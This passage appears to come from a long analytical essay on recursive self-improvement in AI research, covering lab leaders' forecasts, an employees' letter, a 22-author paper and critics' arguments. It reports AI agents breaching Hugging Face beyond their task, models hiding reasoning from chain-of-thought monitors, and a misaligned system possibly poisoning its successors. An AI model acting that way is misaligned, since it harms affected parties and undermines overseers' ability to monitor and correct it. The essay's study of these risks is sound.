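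One possible cause is diminishing returns. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before, tenfold growth in effective compute each year produces only one step a year. To keep capability accelerating, the loop would have to keep raising that growth rate. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, the same tenfold growth makes capability grow exponentially. The paper considers both cases, and anything in between, possible.

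The current approach might also reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. High-quality training data could run out, although models may be able to generate what they need by acting in simulations and in the real world. More advanced systems might need so much computing power that efficiency gains go into running each one rather than running more of them. Any task that still requires a person becomes a bottleneck, which gives companies a stronger reason to automate it.

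The paper does not predict that these frictions will stop progress, and it says it cannot rule out continued acceleration over the next few years. It counts recursive improvement as only one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling up, new paradigms, and large collectives of agents. Genewein (2026) kept the same four routes in *What comes after AGI?*, a November essay for the DeepMind Institute. Rather like Hassabis's fallback, the other routes would give the field something else to try if the loop disappointed.

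The paper also recommends keeping track of quantitative indicators of how far AI research is automated. Google had some by October.

### Google's account after August

In August 2026, Hassabis handed the running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a computer scientist who had joined the lab in 2012. Hassabis became the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). Over the following months, Google's executives began to speak of recursive self-improvement as already happening. None of the statements that follow came from Hassabis, so they are not evidence that he changed his mind.

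Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who came back to work on Gemini, said that the company was starting to get into recursive self-improvement and that Gemini models were helping to create the next Gemini. He was speaking in a round-table video about Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on October 14. As evidence, he cited the series of Flash models released before Argon. He added that the company would be a couple of models further on by the time people saw the video.

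Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave a much more cautious account of the same model than Brin did. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and rated the risk of AI speeding up such research as low for now, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but between April and September the share of proposed code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose only from 7.5 to 11.9 percent. People still had to edit the other 88 percent or so, and they checked every change before release.

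People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out what had gone wrong in training. The first two are close to what Hassabis had said in January was missing. Argon solved only about half of the tasks in one of DeepMind's internal tests.

Google also tracks Gemini's progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, about 30 percent faster than the previous 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and more computing power, not to help from AI.

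This evidence has weaknesses too. The assessment relied on a survey of twelve senior leaders and specialists, and six months is a short time to detect a change in trend. A statistically insignificant result is compatible with no speed-up or a fairly large one. Google also had a reason to favor a finding of low risk, which makes a model easier to release. Still, the report deserves more weight than Brin's video, because it offered measurements rather than an impression and appeared just as he was promoting the opposite message.

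Both accounts could be true. Gemini can help to build Gemini, which meets the loose definition of recursive self-improvement, without yet making the whole process measurably faster. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, proposed a more interesting sign of progress in a post on X. He wrote that the flywheel speeds up when the post-training team starts asking for an allowance of Argon instead of raw chips. A team that did so would be judging that it gained more from the model's work than from extra hardware for its own experiments. The number of such requests would be a useful measure if somebody published it.

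Not everyone in the field thought the process had begun. According to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声*, the firm Gladstone AI reported that same week that most of the researchers it had interviewed, at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, believed recursive self-improvement might begin within 3 to 12 months. The researchers may have been using a stricter definition than Brin.

According to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors later in October that teams in Chrome, Ads and Search had used Argon to ship 35 percent more code with 30 percent fewer errors. He also said he expected further acceleration over the next 12 months. The output of these product teams shows that Argon is a good programming tool, but is little evidence of whether it speeds up the development of the next Gemini. Search Engine Journal's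 *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) adds that investors were told to expect rapid improvement because of recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't attribute the remark to Pichai or anyone else.

Kavukcuoglu made the strongest claim. In an interview with the Financial Times at the end of November, he attributed faster model development and recent performance gains to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in a few months, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Ten days before the interview, he had discussed the subject on DeepMind's podcast, in an episode whose description on moon.fm (2026) calls recursive self-improvement "the topic on everyone's mind".

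That is hard to reconcile with the October report, which attributed Argon's gains to investment and computing power. The later models might have changed this, since six weeks is a long time at the current rate of releases. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the size of the effect, as unwire.hk points out, and investment and computing power could still explain the gains. Alphabet expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects, and Kavukcuoglu named computing infrastructure and custom chips among Google's advantages, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). The same doubt applies to Anthropic's faster progress.

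Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would keep human oversight of the process because it risked losing control as systems became more capable. This is compatible with Hassabis's question in Davos about whether AI could manage without people, but only that question gives a reason to think people are needed for the research itself. If Google's models became able to run the whole cycle, only company policy would keep people involved. In October, a person still checked every code change under that policy, but this will be harder to keep up as agents take over more of the changes from start to finish.

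## Whether the loop should be closed: the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Meta

Kavukcuoglu wants people to oversee the process because Google might otherwise lose control of it, a reason that would still hold if the research no longer needed people. OpenAI's leaders argue similarly. They expect AI to do a large share of AI research by 2028 and write mostly about what people should keep doing after that. Elon Musk of xAI gives an earlier date and says less about the human role. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have addressed the question less directly.

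### OpenAI's target and its changing wording

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the tools his company had already built would help it create better AI systems. He conceded that this was different from an AI updating its own code autonomously, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also proposed that the field first solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His proposal requires alignment only before the wide release of superintelligence, so a company could still automate its research before alignment is solved, as OpenAI has been doing.

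On a livestream in October 2025 with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Altman set two targets. By September 2026, OpenAI would have an AI that could help with research about as well as an intern, and by 2028 it would have a "legitimate AI researcher" that was fully automated. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the second to mean an AI that could handle a whole research project by itself. Nine days after the livestream, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that existing systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%", and that the whole field might need to decide whether to slow development as it got closer to recursive self-improvement.

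OpenAI says it met the intern goal on time. It has also kept the 2028 date, but now promises something more modest for it. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". By September the company was describing an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Perhaps OpenAI always meant the weaker version and oversold it in the livestream. Anyone who checks the forecast in 2028 will need to say which wording they are checking.

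The June essay also contains the company's plainest statement on whether the loop should close: "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." Altman and Pachocki thought full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that a key long-term role for people would be "deciding what is worth doing". Hassabis had said in Davos that current AI couldn't come up with the question, but Altman and Pachocki thought people should keep choosing the questions even if AI learned to.

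The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* presents this as a little awkward, because the essay asks for a way to slow frontier development and then lists an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three goals. The two can be consistent, since a company might sincerely want a way to slow all developers while declining to slow down alone. But this means that OpenAI's preference for keeping people involved depends partly on what its competitors do.

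Altman sounded more worried after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On another podcast that month he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and that he had been waiting for it his whole life, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

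Fortune (2026) explained in its coverage of the breach that Altman uses "singularity" for a gradual change that begins while people are still in control and daily life still seems normal, so his second remark does not claim that the loop has closed. An outside expert told the magazine that a real singularity would also involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, which "didn't happen at all". The agents were trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

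### What Pachocki expects

Pachocki's forecast is the strongest from anyone at OpenAI. In his September 6 essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that he had "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He based this on internal results that he didn't describe, so outsiders have little basis for judging it except his position and record. He expects the systems of the next few years to increasingly drive their own development.

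He argues that AI gets smarter mainly because it runs on larger computers, and that researchers discover new algorithms along the way, usually when they have a lot of compute to experiment with. He sees automated research as a "more dramatic form" of the same thing, another way to turn computing power into intelligence. If he is right, the field doesn't have to wait for AI to become exceptionally creative, but it would still depend on compute, the bottleneck that sceptics of a fast loop tend to stress.

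Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't mean researchers should collectively accelerate the field greatly. Competition is also growing. According to Axios, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Jeff Dean left his post as Google's chief scientist to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first.

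Pachocki sees the core challenge as keeping a place for people in the work of improving AI, rather than automating the research itself. He favours combining two main approaches. One is to strengthen alignment and monitoring while finding ways to keep people in the loop, and the other is to coordinate a slowdown when confidence in those measures is too low. He wants widely mandated safety standards for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

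Nobody would have to find ways to keep people in the research if it could not continue without them, so Pachocki evidently expects that at some point a lab could leave them out and lose little, at least in speed. He is much less specific about what they would do. A person in the loop might simply approve each new generation, or might understand the research well enough to refuse.

### Can the automated researcher solve the safety problem?

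On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI admitted in *Research acceleration* that it did not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely. It added that it should not necessarily pursue rapid RSI, and that the decision must depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices. One reason it gives for building an automated researcher is that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

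This argument has some merit. If AI speeds up research, it should speed up alignment research too. Pachocki points out that progress on safety has been intertwined with progress on capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, was the key to early AI assistants. Monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only once models reasoned in writing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the paper Pachocki co-wrote later that month, reports that AI systems working autonomously have produced better solutions than human experts to at least one AI safety research problem.

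OpenAI's answer, that automated research would also speed up safety work, succeeds only if safety research gains more than capability research does. If both speed up equally, each generation of models gets the same amount of safety work as before, but researchers have fewer months to notice mistakes. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence.

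His essay even gives a reason to expect the opposite. He writes that current training methods generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than skills that are hard to measure. It is much easier to measure whether a training method is more efficient than whether a model will keep its values in a situation nobody has tested, so an automated researcher may well become good at problems like training efficiency first.

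Somebody also has to check the safety researcher's work. OpenAI's main approach is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to soon find a satisfactory theory of how AI generalises unless more powerful AI helps them. They would then have to use that AI's help before they had the theory they need to judge how far to trust it.

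AI can still help with safety research by proposing methods and looking for flaws while people check the results, and that help seems well worth having. But OpenAI's reply is a much better argument for automating some of the research than for closing the loop, because we have the least reason to trust the automated researcher when people stop checking its work.

OpenAI gives no overall figure for how much of its automated work goes to safety, and the evidence from last summer is mixed. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the reinforcement learning compute for Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. But most of the compute freed by the August restrictions on Astra went to work on other models.

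Pachocki thinks a better argument for training much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them to defend against other AI, by securing infrastructure, countering rogue agents in real time and inventing new protections. But he warns against letting this become an excuse for recklessness.

### Musk, Suleyman and Zuckerberg

Musk has given an earlier deadline for full automation than any other lab leader. At the Abundance Summit in March 2026, he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" with xAI's Grok models, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. He thought full automation might come by the end of the year, "but not later" than 2027. When Diamandis asked whether a hard takeoff (a very abrupt rise in AI capability) would follow, Musk replied that it was already happening, according to TeamDay's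 *Elon Musk*, a summary of the interview.

Musk's own company was an unlikely place for this to happen first. TeamDay adds that Musk admitted Grok was behind on coding, the skill Amodei's whole case depends on, and hoped to catch up by the middle of the year. Later that month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported that Musk was rebuilding xAI from the ground up. Musk's range extends to the end of 2027, but he cited little beyond the pace of breakthroughs to support it. The early end of the range expires this month, and xAI's condition at the time is a reason to discount it.

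Musk also did not present the shrinking human role as a problem to solve, but he does want some checks. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026) describes his July proposal that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and that rival labs rather than the government review the most advanced models before release. A review before release would do little about a closed loop, because the lab would use each model internally to build the next one and could go through several generations before releasing anything.

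Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, describes his aim as "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI in the service of people. In a 2025 essay quoted by the Associated Press, he ruled out "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" and asked for AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits". These limits seem incompatible with a system that freely redesigns itself, but they apply to the finished AI. A lab could in principle use a highly automated process to build a tightly limited product, so the quotations don't show how much of the development Suleyman would hand over to AI.

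Zuckerberg's remarks are mostly about pace. In July 2026 he said that AI agents were developing more slowly than he had expected. In September, days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, he implied that this wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The two positions are consistent, since a slowdown is less urgent if agents are developing slowly. In neither case did he say whether he thinks the loop can close. Some of his senior researchers had meanwhile signed a letter asking for a slowdown.

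### The employees' letter

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. It says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the letter asks the American government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

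It does not yet ask anybody to slow down, which made it easier to sign. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total passed 1,200 within a day and that senior executives had signed. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Clark, who also signed, said the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence had too.

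OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. He also quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter is good evidence that many senior people are worried, but it doesn't show what the other 96 percent of those companies' employees think, and "could be close" doesn't specify a date.

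The signatories also disagreed about what they were asking for. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their published comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned response to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Thezvi quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who went further and wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

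Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, thought the letter understated the danger. He was harshest about the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which in his view assumes that AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. He also found "emerging risks" ambiguous, since a reader could take it to mean security breaches and a signatory the end of humanity. He has a point, but the vagueness is probably also why people as far apart as Sawyer and Carroll could sign the letter. They agreed that somebody should build a brake, but had not agreed on when to use it or whether people should stay in the loop permanently.

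### The paper by 22 authors

The paper that Pachocki co-wrote came out on September 28 and makes the argument behind the letter in much more detail. Its 22 authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. None lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although Dawn Song, who is listed under Berkeley, had signed the letter as Meta's vice president of AI research.

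Chan, Winter and colleagues say that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, "and possibly all of it". Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months. The authors ask whether software progress alone could set off an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI compressing years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a lab can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better chips need years of manufacturing and construction.

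By one estimate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The company can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced roughly 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, about a person's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million. The estimate assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its computing power for these researchers. Even if the estimate is far too high, the automated workforce would still be much larger than the few thousand people at a frontier lab.

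More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. The paper measures this with r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the automated workforce then grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and fades if r is below 1. The paper takes central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from earlier work on three areas of AI research. On its averages, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today.

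That calculation assumes full automation and no other bottleneck, and r is very uncertain. In two of the three areas, its 90 percent interval extends below 1, where there would be no acceleration. The authors acknowledge this, and they describe the evidence on compute as mixed because nobody outside the labs knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the models. They also have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They conclude only that a coherent path to an intelligence explosion exists and is consistent with what is known so far.

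The paper repeats the concern that people who do less of the research will lose the expertise to oversee it, and adds that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. It recommends that governments find out how far automation has gone inside the companies, and then develop ways to constrain it, such as limits on how much capabilities may rise within a given period or the option to pause particular research workloads in a data centre. It also warns that a government could use badly designed powers of this kind to hold back every company except one it favours. The paper does not call for a permanent ban on closing the loop.

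Pachocki and Clark work for competitors that are both trying to automate AI research, so their names add some credibility to a paper that calls for outside inspection of this work. Their affiliations are also a reason to be a little wary of the paper's confident claims about the pace of automation, because both companies benefit if people believe they are close. The companies alone hold most of the data needed to test those claims, and the paper's first request is that they share it.

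### Where the lab leaders stand

| Leader | Can the loop close? | By when? | What is missing? | Should people stay in it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | Within a few years; "the near future" (November 2026) | Models can't yet build a successor without human intervention; chips and training time may limit the speed | Yes; wants a legal speed limit to prevent full RSI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Expects AI research by AI to set the pace of progress | Automated researcher by March 2028; no date for full closure | A solution to alignment | Yes, to decide what is worth doing |
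| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Expects current progress could carry into RSI | Systems increasingly drive their own development in the next few years | Reliable alignment and monitoring | Yes, with coordinated slowdowns as needed |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind and Alphabet | Possible, but "an unknown" | No date | The ability to pose new questions; perhaps AGI itself in messy fields | Would prefer more time; his doubt is whether AI can manage without people |
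| Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind | Says RSI already speeds up model development; no clear view on full closure | No date | Nothing specific named | Yes, because of the risk of losing control |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Yes | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Full automation of a process already under way | No clear position; wants rival labs to review models before release |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | No clear position | No date | Nothing specific named | Wants AI "within limits", without high degrees of autonomy |
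| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No clear position | No date; agents slower than he expected | Faster progress on agents, by implication | No clear position; sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown |

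## The view that people will remain necessary: critics and outside researchers

The eight people in the table above all help to run companies that build AI. Many researchers elsewhere expect people to remain necessary for much longer than most of those leaders do. After Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, predicted "a longer journey than Anthropic expects". Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, named data and compute as bottlenecks. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), the DeepLearning.AI article that collected these reactions, called the prospect "distant" and probably dependent on several breakthroughs. DeepLearning.AI opposes any pause in AI research, so sceptics can have a stake in the answer too.

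These doubts are mostly about timing. Other critics give reasons why AI development might continue to need human researchers, though some of their arguments support a weaker conclusion.

### A ceiling on language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the field is improving the wrong kind of system, and the past year's progress hasn't changed his mind. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. If he is right, language models could design better language models many times over without reaching that level, and people would still have to find another approach.

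This conclusion depends on two more assumptions. The first is that AI research requires human-level intelligence in LeCun's broad sense. It may not, since a system with a poor grasp of the physical world could still be very good at designing training runs. The second is that automated researchers would work only on language models. They could try other designs, as people do, though they might not be creative enough to find a good one.

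There is some reason to think they would struggle. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method suits code, but the gains from it don't show that models are improving at the other skills AI research needs.

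Salvaggio also worries that the ideas of a swarm of agents may converge, because the agents are usually copies of one trained model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a related problem in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a model that trains on its own output for too long "collapses" into a narrow range of answers, but he wasn't sure the problem was fundamental. He pointed out that most uses of AI don't need much variety, so the labs have had little reason to fix it.

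Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the most detailed argument about creativity in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task". He hypothesizes that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, which is why sleeping on a problem can help. Today's models can't do this, and he found that research on continual learning mostly tries to stop models from forgetting. He stressed that his ideas still need testing. In one early trial, agents did the engineering well but failed to abandon hopeless approaches, which gives some support to his view.

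Narayanan illustrated the gap with a quip from Patel about how little AI had discovered. But by November, according to Salvaggio, Patel was predicting that AI would match the best human AI researchers within "a couple of months".

The labs usually reply that people have predicted limits before. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a former lab researcher as saying that insiders remember the objections of two and four years ago, which "just turned out to be false". That is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what language models will never do, but a weaker reason to expect them to learn research judgement.

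A better reply is that a loop could get a long way on tasks a computer can check. Narayanan himself accepts that near-term RSI might greatly improve speed and efficiency. More efficient training lets a lab build a more capable model with the same chips, so even a loop that improved only efficiency would make AI more capable. LeCun's fellow prizewinners, Hinton and Bengio, take full automation seriously enough to have put their names to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which says that AI may soon automate all of AI research.

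### A trend without a break

Patel asked Karpathy whether a million copies of him working in parallel would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said yes, but that it would be "business as usual", because the explosion had been going on for decades. Compilers, search engines and autocomplete all helped engineers build the next tool faster, and he sees coding agents as a continuation of this. He had once looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in economic growth figures and couldn't find it. He thinks such inventions spread so slowly that growth stays on the same steady curve, and he expects the same of AI.

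In the Associated Press report, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said that AI models have been helping to build their successors for years. He added that attempts, including Karpathy's, to have models train better models had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

Patel replied to Karpathy that true AGI would differ from earlier tools because it would be "labor itself". He argued that billions of extra minds could invent things, start companies and work out for themselves where they were useful. He also said that the economic growth rate had changed before, rising from about 0.2 percent a year to 2 percent with the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy was suspicious of the early data but said he was willing to be convinced either way. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar argument in the Associated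 Press report. He said that AI works much faster than people, so the process speeds up as AI does more of it, and he thought the companies were now much closer to the bigger leaps.

National growth figures are a poor way to detect a closed loop because they cover the whole economy. A lab could double its pace of research for years before anyone noticed the change in them. METR's November study of Anthropic is a better source, and it found that the company's pace of research had roughly doubled. According to Salvaggio, METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, though "with substantial uncertainty", and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. If the estimate holds up, research has sped up beyond its earlier trend in at least one company.

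More importantly, the trend could stay smooth and still end with no people involved. Karpathy thinks the most likely outcome is a gradual loss of human understanding and control. His argument is a reason to doubt a sudden jump, but not to think that people will remain necessary.

His opinion of the tools has changed a lot since that interview. In March 2026 he said he hadn't typed a line of code since December, according to *The Loopy Era of AI* (2026), a listener's summary of a podcast. That month he attracted attention with autoresearch, an AI agent that runs experiments by itself. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left it running overnight and reported 37 experiments and a 19 percent gain in performance. Fortune (2026) noted that autoresearch wasn't quite recursive self-improvement, because the agent wasn't refining its own training.

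Karpathy wrote that the goal was to engineer agents that make "the fastest research progress", according to *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (2026). He joined Anthropic in May. Both facts are consistent with his view of history, since he always expected the tools to improve, but Anthropic's leaders expect something much less like business as usual.

### What is left over becomes the job

In their best-known essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. Electricity changed factories enormously, but this took about 40 years, because owners gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with an electric one and had to rebuild the factory around the new technology and retrain the workers.

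In his keynote, Narayanan applied this to software engineering, which he divides into three layers: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and testing, maintaining and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. AI is shrinking the middle layer, but he estimates that this was only about a third of the work. The other two layers are, if anything, growing. He expects AI research to change in the same way, with people doing less building and more evaluation. He compares this to ships, where engines replaced the rowers but the crew still had to steer, and steering became a set of specialised jobs.

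He also has evidence that agents still need supervision. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He calls an agent reliable if it succeeds consistently, handles small changes, detects its own failures and avoids disasters when it fails. Reliability matters a great deal in a closed loop, because an agent that doesn't detect a failure may build the next experiment on a bad result. With no person checking, the error could carry over into the next model.

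The labs' public disclosures fit his account so far. In an October 2026 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The limit to disclosed systems is important because they also found that the labs do not report systematically on how much of their research is done by AI.

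But the work left for people can shrink to nothing. Patel suggested to Karpathy that when AI does 99 percent of a job, the person who does the last 1 percent becomes extremely valuable, because the rest of the job depends on them. Their wages might rise until AI can do that part too, and then collapse. Narayanan's view predicts rising demand for human judgement at AI labs, but one would also expect that demand to rise shortly before AI could improve itself without people.

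AI labs also have unusually strong reasons to automate the work still left to people. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown, despite Hinton's prediction that they would be nearly extinct by now, and that translators have mostly kept their jobs. But a hospital has patients and regulators who may insist on a person, while a lab that runs experiments on its own models is the only customer for that work. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI could run complete research cycles, companies would do whatever they could to remove people from them.

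Narayanan says that his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an example. He calls RSI "achievable in the lab" but denies that it would automatically bring humanlike AI, an economic transformation or superintelligence, which he treats as separate kinds of progress. He also thinks the term covers too much. At one end, a model suggests tweaks, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which he dismisses as "glorified hyperparameter search" (trying out many settings to see which does best). At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas go into AI.

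His keynote is therefore partly a forecast and partly a plea. He warns that automating peer review would give AI control of the direction of research, and says that keeping people in charge will take hard work and policy. Altman and Pachocki also want people to keep deciding what is worth doing. Neither his position nor theirs implies that research would stop if people no longer made those decisions.

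### Automation soon, with or without a takeoff

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismisses the question of whether automation will happen. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), he wrote that agents would expand each frontier lab's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. He doubted that there would be one recognisable moment when automation happened.

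Ball is unsure what automating AI research would do. He compares it to watching one Bugatti pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference is huge to the driver, but a bystander may hardly notice it. Automated research might likewise produce the same kind of progress faster, perhaps with diminishing returns. Ten times as much compute might raise a model's reliability from 90 to 99 percent, and the next tenfold increase only to 99.9. Or the second car might have taught itself to fly, in a way its passengers could describe but hadn't designed. Ball doesn't say which outcome he thinks is more likely.

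Ball openly asks his readers to assume that automation is near instead of arguing for it. He also assumes that much of AI research reduces to software engineering. Narayanan would presumably answer that even software engineering doesn't reduce to writing code. If the deciding and checking prove hard to automate, Ball's hundreds of thousands of agents will still need people to direct them, and the labs may not have enough of those people.

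Ball thinks the prospect of AI improving itself justifies targeted policy whichever outcome occurs. His *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) opens with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on the day Part I appeared. OpenAI said the model had helped to engineer itself.

Others expect AI to speed up its own development without setting off runaway progress. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but doesn't think it leads to a fast takeoff. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Both could be right about the pace even if AI did all the research without people.

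### What 25 researchers said

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, and another four had done so before. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The other five came from non-profits, large technology companies and a start-up.

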